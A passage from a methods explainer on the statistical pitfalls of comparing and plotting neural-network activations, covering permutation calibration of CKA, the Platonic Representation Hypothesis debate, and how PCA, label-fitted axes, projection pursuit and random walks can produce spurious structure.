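Ordinary CKA has a larger problem because its baseline differs between layers. If the effective dimension ranges from 20 to 400 across the layers of both networks, the baseline with 1,024 inputs ranges from 0.02 to 0.28. The search will tend to select the layers with the highest baseline, so the reported score will be about 0.28 even if no layers are related.

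### Calibrating by shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both confounders with a permutation test. For a comparison of vision and language models on captioned photographs, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, s.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, so that each photograph is paired with a random caption. Use the same order for all the model's layers.
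3. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Sort all the maxima, including s, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. The p-value is the number of shuffled maxima at least as large as s, plus one, divided by 201.

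Shuffling preserves each model's norms, anisotropy and effective dimension, and breaks only the correspondence between the two models' inputs. The null therefore has the right baseline even if the vectors are not Gaussian. In the example above, the thresholds would be close to the baselines of 0.43 and 0.80, and the raw scores of 0.57 and 0.85 would both become about 0.25, which is the true CKA.

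Each shuffle in the null must include the layer search, because the observed score is the maximum over all pairs of layers. If the threshold is set for a single pair, 5 per cent of unrelated pairs will exceed it, so with 144 independent pairs at least one would almost certainly do so. Neighbouring layers are correlated, which lowers the effective number of comparisons. Using the same shuffle for every layer keeps those correlations in the null. Gröger and colleagues confirmed the problem with random data, where the maximum of separately calibrated scores still rose with the number of layers.

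The test also assumes that any input could be exchanged for any other. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so shuffling them individually would make the threshold too low. A restricted shuffle that keeps each text together avoids this.

### Do networks converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that neural networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main evidence was that neighbour overlap between vision and language models rose with the language models' ability.

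Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They paired language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with vision models from five families, which gave 204 model pairs, and used the best pair of layers for each. They then correlated each similarity score with the language models' capability, before and after calibration.

| Score | Correlation with capability, before | After |
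|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the apparent global convergence came largely from width and depth, and propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. As further evidence, they computed a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs of inputs and so depends on exact local distances. Its raw value was near 1, but after calibration it was about 0.

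After calibration, all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. A correlation of 0.45 is also still a positive trend, so the paper's phrase "largely disappears" overstates the result for linear CKA. Gröger and colleagues present their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, since full convergence would imply shared neighbours. They add that similarity has no true scale to check against, so they lack evidence for global convergence but have not disproved it.

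Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself can remove a trend. The threshold for a maximum score depends on the layers with the highest baseline, which may not be the layers that score highest. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a highest baseline of 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.22. A larger model scores 0.40 at a layer with a low baseline, but another of its layers has a baseline of 0.30. Its calibrated score is only 0.14, so it now ranks below the small model.

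They tested four families of language models against 17 vision models and measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size.

| Family | Trend in the best-layer CKA, before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia kept its trend because its raw score grew faster with size than the threshold did. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. The evidence from LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA is limited because each has only three model sizes. Still, a researcher who wants to compare effect sizes, not just test for significance, should fix the layers beforehand or use debiased CKA.

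The two studies' results for debiased CKA conflict. Its baseline is zero at every layer, so calibration should barely change it. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06, but in Gröger and colleagues' data the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01. One study computed the trend across all pairs of models and the other within each family, but calibration should have had little effect in either case.

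Preprocessing matters at least as much. With Huh and colleagues' method, which clips extreme values and L2-normalises, the trends for BLOOMZ at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the mean of the shuffled scores. With L2 normalisation alone, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Oversized coordinates are a plausible cause of the reversal, because clipping limits them and L2 normalisation does not. Because the trend changes sign with the preprocessing, it is weak evidence for or against convergence.

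Neighbour overlap also depends on how many inputs the study uses. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are about 1 per cent of the dataset, so two "neighbours" may share little more than a broad topic. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the vision model DINOv2 with a language model and found that the overlap for k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when k increased in proportion to the number of inputs.

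A fixed k becomes a stricter test as the dataset grows, because the nearest inputs become more alike. But this does not explain the whole drop, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their overlap on the same datasets. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. On this view, the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration reflects those broad categories, even though it is called "local".

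Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. Among recent ones, better performance on reasoning tests no longer came with greater similarity to DINOv2, although the earlier trend partly held for tests of language prediction.

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, LeCun (2026) proved that certain networks trained separately on images and text learn the same representation up to a rotation. These networks learn by predicting the representation of one observation from another, and the theorem requires both observations to come from the same scene. Language models instead learn from parts of a single document, and LeCun gives this as the reason they align with vision only at large scale. The theorem therefore supports the hypothesis under particular training conditions but does not guarantee convergence for language models in general.

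In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one language model can use another's vectors. They took one model's vector for "France", rotated and rescaled it, and put it in place of a second model's vector for "Germany" in a sentence about the capital of Germany. The swap succeeded if the second model answered "Paris". Across 12 models, the median success rate was 41 per cent, compared with 55 per cent when the replacement came from the second model itself. A high baseline cannot explain a specific correct answer, so this result is stronger evidence of shared structure than a similarity score. The test covered only language models, so it does not show whether vision models share that structure.

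### When equivalent networks look different

Calibration cannot correct a score that measures the wrong kind of difference. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) describe four neurons that represent an angle and whose preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or 0 if that cosine is negative.

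If the neurons prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, stimuli at those four angles each activate one neuron, and their activation vectors are orthogonal. If all the preferred directions shift by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons at 0.71, and the activation vectors of neighbouring stimuli have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A linear readout recovers the angle perfectly from either arrangement, and no angle is special, so the shift doesn't change what the network can do. But the CKA between the two arrangements is only 0.82.

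Calibrating by permutation increases the error in this example. The four stimuli are equally far apart in the first arrangement, so every pairing with the second gives the same CKA of 0.82. The threshold therefore equals the observed score, and the calibrated similarity is 0 even though the networks are equivalent. More generally, shuffling tests only whether matched inputs score higher than mismatched ones, so it cannot show that shifting one network's preferred directions would have raised the score.

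Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in trained networks. They trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. The further apart two networks' preferred directions were, the lower their CKA, with a correlation of −0.91. Reconstruction error had no clear relation to the shift (correlation 0.03).

The effect shrinks when many neurons with broad responses cover the same range of angles. In the idealised case, shifting the preferred directions changes the cosine between two stimuli by up to 0.5 with four neurons but only 0.025 with 16. Using a wider network does not guarantee a smaller effect, because training sometimes left a wider network with only four active neurons or four distinct preferred directions. The networks are equivalent only for tasks that treat all angles alike, so the shift may make a real difference if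 upright images matter more than tilted ones.

If a symmetry is known, a researcher can rotate the inputs to one network, keep the best score over all rotations, and repeat that search for every shuffle. Correcting for an unidentified symmetry is much harder.

Structure in the inputs can also make different networks look alike, a problem that Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth credit earlier studies with identifying. Suppose half the images in a dataset show indoor scenes and half show outdoor scenes. Two networks place these groups far apart but arrange the images within each group differently. Their CKA is close to 1, although they share only the indoor/outdoor distinction. With 1,024 images, random pairing gives a CKA of about 0.001, so the score easily passes calibration.

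Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA was zero for two unrelated random networks given the same inputs, but those inputs were Gaussian noise, which has no such groups. For structured inputs, a comparison with untrained networks would show how much of the similarity comes from the data and how much from learning.

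## Choosing the axes of a linear projection

A plot of activation vectors shows one point per vector but only two of several thousand dimensions. In a linear projection, each plotted coordinate is the dot product of the vector with a fixed direction of length 1, called an axis. Some ways of choosing the axes hide real structure, and others produce separation and shapes from pure noise.

### How PCA finds its axes

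PCA chooses the directions in which the data vary most. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, define PC1 as the direction of unit length with the greatest variance, and PC2 as the direction at right angles to PC1 with the greatest remaining variance. Later components continue in the same way. The calculation has four steps:

1. Centre the vectors.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair of coordinates.
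3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that it stretches or shrinks without turning. These are the components, and the stretching factor of each (its eigenvalue) is the variance along it.
4. Take the dot product of each centred vector with the components of largest variance.

The centred vectors from the earlier examples are (−4, −3), (−1, 1) and (5, 2). Their two coordinates have variances of 14 and 4.67 and a covariance of 7. PC1 is the direction (0.88, 0.47), with a variance of 17.7, or 95 per cent of the total. The three points lie at −4.9, −0.4 and 5.4 along PC1.

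PCA uses only the covariance matrix, so very different datasets can have the same components. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians and a line drawing of a dinosaur. The components must also be orthogonal, even if the factors that generated the data are not. If the data vary equally along two directions 45 degrees apart, PC1 lies halfway between them and PC2 is at right angles to PC1, so neither component matches a factor.

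Some studies skip the centring. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, which plots activations of GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, does so to keep the origin in place. Without centring, PC1 tends to point towards the mean. If every vector has a shared offset of norm 10 and a remainder of norm 1, the direction of the offset accounts for 99 per cent of the sum of squares, although the offset does not distinguish the vectors from one another.

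### What a two-axis plot leaves out

The squared distance between two points is their squared distance in the plot plus their squared distance in the remaining dimensions. Two points are therefore at least as far apart in the full space as they are in the plot, and points that coincide in the plot may be any distance apart. Gaussian points that are 90.5 apart in 4,096 dimensions are typically about 2 apart when projected onto two random axes. In Hollowell's emotion study, PC1 and PC2 together account for 40 per cent of the variance, so the plot leaves out 60 per cent of the average squared distance between emotions.

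A direction that holds little of the variance can still matter. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to the class of the input. Another has a mean of 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class. If the classes are equally common, the second coordinate holds 1 per cent of the variance, yet its class means are 20 within-class standard deviations apart. Holmström and colleagues found an example in a real model, Qwen3-8B, which has language information outside its dominant directions.

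Plotting more pairs of axes is of limited help. The encyclopaedia entry *Projection Pursuit* notes that ten dimensions already give 45 pairwise plots, and that it is easy to construct data with obvious structure that none of these plots shows.

A component's share of the variance also depends on the number of points. With n points, at most n − 1 components have any variance, so their average share is at least 1/(n − 1). In 4,096 dimensions, PC1 holds about 12 per cent of the variance for ten vectors of isotropic noise, but under 1 per cent for 171 vectors. The emotion study has 171 vectors, and its PC1 holds 26.7 per cent of the variance, far more than isotropic noise would give.

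### When the leading components track norm or position

Suppose 99 tokens have norm 10 and unrelated directions, and the first token of the text has norm 500. PC1 then points almost exactly along the first token's vector and accounts for 96 per cent of the variance. The first token lies at 495 on this axis, and the other 99 cluster near −5. If we L2-normalise the vectors before PCA, the same direction accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance.

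The visualisation study found this problem in both GPT-2 and LLaMA. In LLaMA, almost any token has a large norm when it comes first, so removing the special token that normally starts a text would probably make the next token the outlier. It is safer to leave the first vector out of the PCA or to normalise.

Norm growth with depth causes the same problem in plots that combine layers. A vector of norm 100 contributes a hundred times as much to the sum of squares as one of norm 10, so the late layers determine the axes. The study reports that the norms of the late layers dominated all other variation until the vectors were scaled to unit length, after which a steady progression from layer to layer appeared in both models.

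In the middle layers, the attention and feed-forward outputs occupied separate regions of the PCA plots with and without normalisation, so differences in norm cannot fully explain the separation. The plotted points were averages over 128 texts for GPT-2 and 64 for LLaMA. Averaging 128 independent vectors shrinks their random spread elevenfold, which can make overlapping groups look well separated. But a UMAP plot of individual vectors also showed distinct regions, so averaging is unlikely to have created the separation. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would show whether the architecture alone produces this separation.

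The leading components can also track token position. Earlier work found that GPT-2's positional embeddings form a helix. To isolate position, the visualisation study averaged the activations over texts and middle layers, normalised them and plotted all 15 pairs of the first six components. GPT-2 showed a clear positional pattern in every pair. In LLaMA, the early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud, and the pattern disappeared in pairs of later components. Leaving out the first token and the normalisation made little difference in either model.

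The GPT-2 pattern has independent support, because anyone can inspect the model's positional vectors directly. LLaMA has no such vectors and instead encodes position by rotating vectors inside its attention heads. The study could not determine whether the tail comes from this rotation or from features converging as context accumulates. Averaging over context would give a similar tail, because the average of t independent vectors of norm 1 has a norm of about 1/√t, which is 0.5 after four tokens and 0.03 after 1,024, and each new token changes the average less. Curves through ordered points need a further control, because PCA also produces such curves when applied to a random walk.

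If one group of prompts is longer than another, a component that tracks position can separate the groups whatever the prompts are about. Colouring the plot by norm and then by position, and correlating both with each component, will usually reveal this.

### Axes fitted to labels

PCA does not use class labels, so to show a particular contrast, such as true against false statements, researchers often draw an axis from the mean of one class to the mean of the other. This axis will separate the classes even when the data are pure noise.

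Suppose each of two classes has m vectors of independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate. Each coordinate of a class mean has variance 1/m, so each coordinate of the difference between the means has variance 2/m. Over d coordinates, the norm of the difference is about √(2d/m). The axis points along this difference, so the projected class means are this distance apart, while the projected points within each class have a standard deviation of about 1.

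With 50 noise vectors per class in 4,096 dimensions, the fitted points separate by √(2d/m) ≈ 12.8 standard deviations along the difference of class means. New points were not used to choose this axis, so both classes have an expected coordinate of 0 on it. The means of 50 new points per class would differ by only about 0.2 standard deviations, through sampling error.

| Points per class | Separation of fitted noise, d = 768 | Separation of fitted noise, d = 4,096 | Expected separation of new points |
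|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 | 12.8 | 0 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.55 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 |

Real activations vary mostly in fewer than d directions, so the effective dimension from the discussion of CKA roughly replaces d. If the effective dimension is 50 and each class has 50 points, the fitted separation is about 1.4 standard deviations.

Plots of condition averages are especially vulnerable because they contain few points. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, studied a game in which a model sees a made-up word such as "baf" and answers left or right. Occasionally, a hidden change of context reverses all the correct answers. In some sessions, the models inferred the reversal from a single error and applied it to words they had not yet seen in the new context. Zeng and Wang plotted eight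 average vectors, one for each combination of context, response and outcome. Their three axes were the differences between the two contexts, the two responses and the two outcomes, made orthogonal.

Eight independent Gaussian vectors in 4,096 dimensions, projected onto axes of this kind, would form a nearly perfect cube. Its edges would be about 45 standard deviations long, and its corners would be displaced by only about 1 standard deviation. A regular box in such a plot is therefore not evidence of an orderly code.

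Zeng and Wang used the plots only as illustrations and ran their tests in a much larger space. In one test, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two contexts apart on one pair of words, then applied it to a different pair. Its accuracy was 0.85 in sessions where the model had inferred the reversal and 0.75 in the others. An axis fitted to noise would score about 0.5 on the new pair, so these accuracies are much better evidence than the plots.

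### Why a few points can always be separated

An axis w gives the point xᵢ the coordinate w · xᵢ. If we choose a target coordinate yᵢ for each of n points, we get n linear equations in the d unknown entries of w. These equations have a solution for every choice of targets if the points are linearly independent, as random points are when n ≤ d.

Setting the targets to 1 for one class and −1 for the other separates the classes perfectly, whichever points belong to which class. A hundred points in 4,096 dimensions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, about 10³⁰, all linearly separable. The projection can even map each class to a single point on the axis. Perfect separation of the fitted points is therefore not evidence that the labels reflect structure in the data.

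The problem can persist even when there are more points than dimensions. For n = 2d random points in d dimensions, a hyperplane through the origin can separate half of all possible two-class labellings.

### What random axes can show

Random axes avoid this kind of fitting, but they hide most structure. The coordinate of a d-dimensional vector x on a random axis is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of ‖x‖/√d. If the vectors have similar norms and are nearly orthogonal, their coordinates look like independent draws from a single Gaussian. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian.

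A random projection can hide clear structure in the data. Suppose two clusters in 4,096 dimensions have centres 10 apart and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The clusters hardly overlap when projected onto the axis joining their centres. On a typical random axis, the centres are only 10/√4096 ≈ 0.16 apart, so the plot shows what looks like a single cluster.

Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, proved that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The squared norm divided by the number of dimensions must converge to a fixed distribution as that number grows, and the dot product of two independent vectors, divided by the same number, must tend to 0. If the norms differ, the projection is a mixture of Gaussians with the same centre but different widths. A dense core with a wide halo may therefore reflect only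 a mixture of short and long vectors.

Activation vectors often break the condition on dot products because they share an offset or have an oversized coordinate. In the earlier example, one entry out of 1,000 is 100 for half the inputs and −100 for the rest. A random axis typically gives that entry a weight of about 0.03, which puts the two halves about 6 standard deviations apart. Random axes therefore reveal structure that accounts for a large share of the variance, but miss most other structure.

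Dümbgen and Zerial therefore warn against concluding that data are Gaussian because several projections look Gaussian. Trying more random axes is a slow way to find a non-Gaussian projection. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions of the result for a fixed number of points and dimensions, and a lower bound on how long this search takes.

### What a search over axes can find

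Projection pursuit searches for the axes along which the data look most interesting, for example least Gaussian, instead of trying axes at random. When dimensions outnumber points, it can find such axes even in data with no structure, for the same reason that any labelling is separable. The targets yᵢ need not be class labels, so two sets of targets, one for each axis, can place the projected points on any shape.

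For n noise vectors in d dimensions, the shape's standard deviation along each axis is about √(d/n) times that of the noise. A hundred noise vectors in 4,096 dimensions can therefore form a ring with a radius of about 9 on a suitable pair of axes, although on random axes they form a blob with a standard deviation of 1.

Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, showed which distributions projections of Gaussian data can approximate as the number of dimensions p and the number of points n both grow. If p/n grows without bound, projections can approximate any distribution. If p/n tends to a positive constant, they can approximate some non-Gaussian distributions but not all. All projections look Gaussian only if p/n tends to 0. Zhou and Montanari (2022), in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*, study the fixed-ratio case for projections onto several axes at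 once.

A hundred prompts in a model with 4,096 dimensions give a ratio of 41, well into the range where false findings are a risk, while a million independent vectors would give 0.004. Bickel and colleagues also show that Gaussian data still look Gaussian when projected onto axes that combine only a few of the original coordinates. Using only such axes would protect an analysis of activations from false findings, but the analysis would also miss any structure spread over many coordinates.

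The control should repeat the same search for axes on structureless data with the same number of points and dimensions. For axes fitted to labels, the control shuffles the labels and refits the axes each time, just as the calibration of CKA repeats the search over layers. Picking the most striking of 15 component pairs is also a search, so the control should include the same selection from the structureless data.

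Zeng and Wang's parallelism score involves a search of this kind. To test whether a change of context, for example, shifts the activations in the same direction under all conditions, they try 24 ways of pairing the conditions and keep the best. Their null correctly recomputes the best pairing after scrambling the coordinates of each condition separately. But the scrambling also moves the high-variance coordinates to different places in each condition, so the scrambled vectors overlap less than unrelated vectors with the original variances would, and the null is probably too low. The comparison between sessions with and without inference avoids this problem because it shuffles whole sessions between the two groups.

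### Clusters drawn from Gaussian samples

A projection method can also create clusters by how it selects and combines points. In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird (2025) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images. Some used an activation function that acts on each neuron separately, and others used one that treats all directions alike. To see whether activations gathered along the axes of individual neurons, Bird took the plane spanned by each pair of neurons and kept the vectors with more than 75 per cent of their norm in that plane. Bird then overlaid all the planes in one plot.

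As a control, Bird applied the method to 60,000 Gaussian samples in 24 dimensions, with randomly rotated axes. The samples have no preferred direction, yet many of the plots showed dense or sparse patches along the axes.

The cause is repeated counting of the same samples. On average, only about seven of the 60,000 samples pass the threshold in each of the 276 planes, which gives about 1,860 plotted points in total. A sample very close to one axis passes in all 23 planes that contain that axis, so it appears 23 times. About 23 samples should lie that close to an axis, and they supply more than a quarter of the plotted points. A chance surplus of two or three such samples is enough to make a visible patch.

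In a second control, Bird drew data uniformly between 0 and 1 in 3,072 dimensions, to imitate the range of image pixels, and mapped them into 24 dimensions with a random matrix. This produced stronger clusters, with dense patches along the diagonals. The original vectors share a large offset because all their entries are positive, so unrelated pairs have a mean cosine similarity of 0.75. Standardising each coordinate before the mapping removed most of the pattern.

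Bird considers the repeated-counting effect slight and concludes that neither artefact explains the main result. The comparison supports this, because both kinds of network went through the same projection but the results differed. During training, the number of plotted points rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 in networks whose activation function acts on each neuron separately, and stayed near 2,000 in the others. The artefacts matter more when interpreting faint patches in a single plot, especially for wider networks, where fewer vectors pass the threshold.

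### Other axes to try

Separately fitted PCA plots are hard to compare. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so one plot may be the mirror image of another. If PC1 and PC2 have similar variances, a small change in the data can swap or rotate them. A shared basis avoids both problems. In the visualisation study, a fitted PCA can be reused on new data with the plot's limits held fixed. Zeng and Wang drew both groups of sessions in one coordinate system with the same ranges and viewing angle.

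Projecting two groups onto shared axes does not remove the effects of fitting those axes. Suppose the axes are fitted to class means from both groups, weighted equally, but one group's means are averaged over 10 sessions and the other's over 100. In pure noise, the 10-session means would lie about ten times as far apart on the shared axes because they are noisier. Using the same number of sessions in each group prevents this difference.

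| Axes | What they test | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on half the data, with only the other half plotted | Whether a separation holds for new points | Keep all tokens from one text in the same half |
| Later components, such as PC3 to PC6 | Whether a pattern exists outside the directions dominated by norm or position | Apply the same choice of plots to the null |
| Fitted on one condition, with another condition plotted | Whether both conditions vary in the same directions | Repeat with the conditions exchanged, since each basis hides what is unique to the other condition |
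| One basis fitted on all groups | Whether the groups occupy different positions | Use equal numbers of points from each group |

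## PCA of ordered data: curves that a random walk also draws

PCA does not use the order of the points, but when each point in a series is the previous point plus a step, the leading components are smooth waves along the series, even if every step is random. This affects plots of activation vectors across tokens or layers and of a network's weights during training.

### Why random steps produce smooth waves

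Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the shape of these waves. If a walk takes n steps of length 1 in independent random directions, in a space with many more dimensions than n, the steps are nearly orthogonal. The dot product of the positions after s and t steps is therefore about the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. For example, the positions after 10 and 30 steps have a dot product of about 10. These dot products vary little between walks, and they determine the PCA plot, so every such walk gives nearly the same plot.

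The points' coordinates along each component form an eigenvector of the table, once the positions are centred. The eigenvectors are easiest to find from the table's inverse, which turns a series u into 2uₜ − uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₊₁, except at the ends. For a cosine wave, this operation returns the same wave multiplied by a constant:

2 cos(at) − cos(a(t − 1)) − cos(a(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos a) cos(at).

The eigenvectors are therefore cosine waves. Setting a = πk/n gives the k-th component, which completes k half-periods over the walk. Its eigenvalue is the reciprocal of the constant, or about n²/(π²k²) when k is much smaller than n. The squared distances of all the points from their mean add up to about n²/6, and the component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by this total.

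In a high-dimensional random walk, the k-th principal component is a cosine with k half-periods and accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61 per cent for PC1, 15 per cent for PC2 and 7 per cent for PC3. The table shows the coordinates for a walk of 1,000 steps of length 1.

| Component | Share of variance | Start | Quarter | Middle | Three-quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 61% | 14.2 | 10.1 | 0 | −10.1 | −14.2 |
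| PC2 | 15% | 7.1 | 0 | −7.1 | 0 | 7.1 |
| PC3 | 7% | 4.7 | −3.4 | 0 | 3.4 | −4.7 |

In PCA of a random walk, the first two components hold 76 per cent of the variance and the first 12 about 95 per cent. Figures this high therefore don't show that a plot faithfully summarises a simple process.

### The parabola and its turning point

Two waves of different frequencies plotted against each other form a Lissajous curve, which for PC1 and PC2 is a parabola. In the example above, PC2 = PC1²/14.2 − 7.1.

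Along the parabola, PC1 moves steadily from one side to the other, while PC2 falls until the middle and then returns to its starting value. A reader could easily read this as a two-phase process in which the network develops one property throughout and acquires another that it later loses.

In the full space, the walk keeps moving away from its start rather than turning back. Its distance from the start is about 22 after 500 steps and about 32 after 1,000. Plotting this distance is a quick check on any claim that a process reverses.

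A random walk with only ten points, comparable in length to a series of ten training checkpoints, already has 62 per cent of its variance in PC1 and 16 per cent in PC2.

PC2 can turn before or after the midpoint of a random walk, depending on how step length changes. If the steps in the first half are twice as long as those in the second, PC2 turns about 36 per cent of the way through. If the steps in the second half are twice as long, it turns at about 64 per cent. A falling learning rate could therefore produce an early turn in a plot of training, and layers that add increasingly long vectors to the residual stream could produce a late turn in a plot of depth.

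### How closely training resembles a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested the derivation on a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. For the first five components, the predicted and observed waves generally differed by less than the width of the plotted lines. With 1,000 steps in 1,000 dimensions and correlated noise, the curves were noisier but still recognisable. The result holds for any step distribution with mean zero and finite variance, provided the steps vary in many more directions than there are steps.

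A strong enough pull towards a centre removes the curves. In an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, each step combines a random move with a move back towards the centre by a fraction α of the current distance. Over 1,000 steps, the plots for α = 0.0001 were almost identical to those of a random walk, while those for α = 0.1 did not show the curves.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then recorded the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, at 1,500 successive steps at the start, middle and end of training. They projected the weights onto 30,000 random directions to make PCA feasible. The plots from the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The main difference was that PC1 held more variance, which suggests a steady drift in one direction. PC2 still formed a parabola, so real movement in one direction does not prevent the artefact.

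The classifier reached 71 per cent accuracy on test images, so it was certainly learning. A plot that resembles a random walk is therefore not evidence that the steps were aimless, because the plot does not show what they achieved.

### Phantom oscillations

In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that PCA also produces waves from smooth signals and from signals shifted in time relative to one another. Dyer and Kording compare this result to the much older finding that PCA of natural images yields components resembling sine waves because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

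*Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* explains the mechanism. In many series, the covariance between two moments depends mainly on the time between them. The covariance matrix is then nearly constant along each diagonal, or approximately Toeplitz. Multiplying a signal by such a matrix changes the strength of each frequency without mixing frequencies. Sine waves are therefore approximate eigenvectors, and in smooth signals the slowest waves have the most variance.

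Shifting a signal has a similar effect. Konstantin (2012) made a signal from 50 random values, each repeated five times, and created 1,000 copies shifted by random amounts. The principal components of the copies were sine and cosine waves, although the signal was random. If we plot the copies on a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, they form a ring, and each copy's position on the ring depends only on its shift. Activation traces from texts in which the same event happens at different tokens could form such a ring from the misalignment alone.

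Some waves in PCA plots have a different origin. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei and applied PCA to the vectors learned for each number of protons. The paper gives two signs of phantom oscillations, which are that each component has its own frequency and that lower frequencies explain more variance. In its own data, however, the first two components separate even from odd proton numbers.

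The even–odd split is strong evidence against a random walk. A pattern that reverses at every point has the highest possible frequency, so PCA of a random walk would put it in the last component, which holds about 0.015 per cent of the variance for a walk of 100 points. The slower periodic pattern in the same plot is less distinctive and would need to be compared with a null.

### The dispute over rotations in motor cortex

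A similar problem led to a dispute in neuroscience over how the brain controls movement. In 2012, Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in monkeys' motor cortex rotates during reaching movements, in the same direction whatever the reach. They used jPCA, a method that fits a rotation to the first six principal components and plots the plane in which the rotation is strongest. They took this as evidence that motor cortex works as a dynamical system, in which the current state of the neural population drives the next, rather than simply encoding properties of the movement.

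Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, argued for the simpler explanation that a population will seem to rotate whenever its neurons reach their peaks in a consistent order. For example, if one neuron's activity follows a sine and another's a cosine, plotting the first against the second gives a circle. They found such an order in Churchland and colleagues' data, which covered 218 neurons and 108 types of reach. When Lebedev's team shuffled the types of reach separately for each neuron, the principal components still formed curves.

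They also simulated 218 neurons with no properties specific to motor cortex. Each neuron had one burst of activity, with a random height, one millisecond after the previous neuron's. jPCA showed circles when the sequence started at different times for different types of reach, but not when all the neurons peaked together.

The simulation also showed that jPCA can miss a sequence. By default, the method subtracts each neuron's average over all types of reach. If the sequence is the same for every reach, this removes most of it, and jPCA returns noise even though the neurons still fire in order. Starting the sequence 100 milliseconds later for half the reaches in the shuffled data brought the circles back. Finding no rotation in shuffled data is therefore poor evidence that the original rotation reflected more than a sequence. Lebedev and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier study by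 Michaels and colleagues, who had also obtained rotations from simulated sequences but valued jPCA highly.

Later papers still disagree about the rotations. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in monkeys' motor and somatosensory cortex when a load pushed against their arms, and argues that these rotations fit a system that corrects movements using feedback. *Methylphenidate modulates motor cortical dynamics and behavior* treats the rotations as a large and useful signal that begins just before a movement and ends with it, but acknowledges that their nature is still under study. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, attribute the rotations to waves of activity that travel across the cortex.

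The simulated neurons in the 2019 criticism did fire in sequence, and the circles disappeared without that sequence. Dyer and Kording therefore go too far when they cite that criticism as proof that jPCA finds rotations "even if they do not exist". The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that rotation is a sign of ordered activity but several mechanisms can produce the order. The surrogate-data test in the speech study discussed earlier addresses part of this problem.

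### Curves mistaken for findings in machine learning

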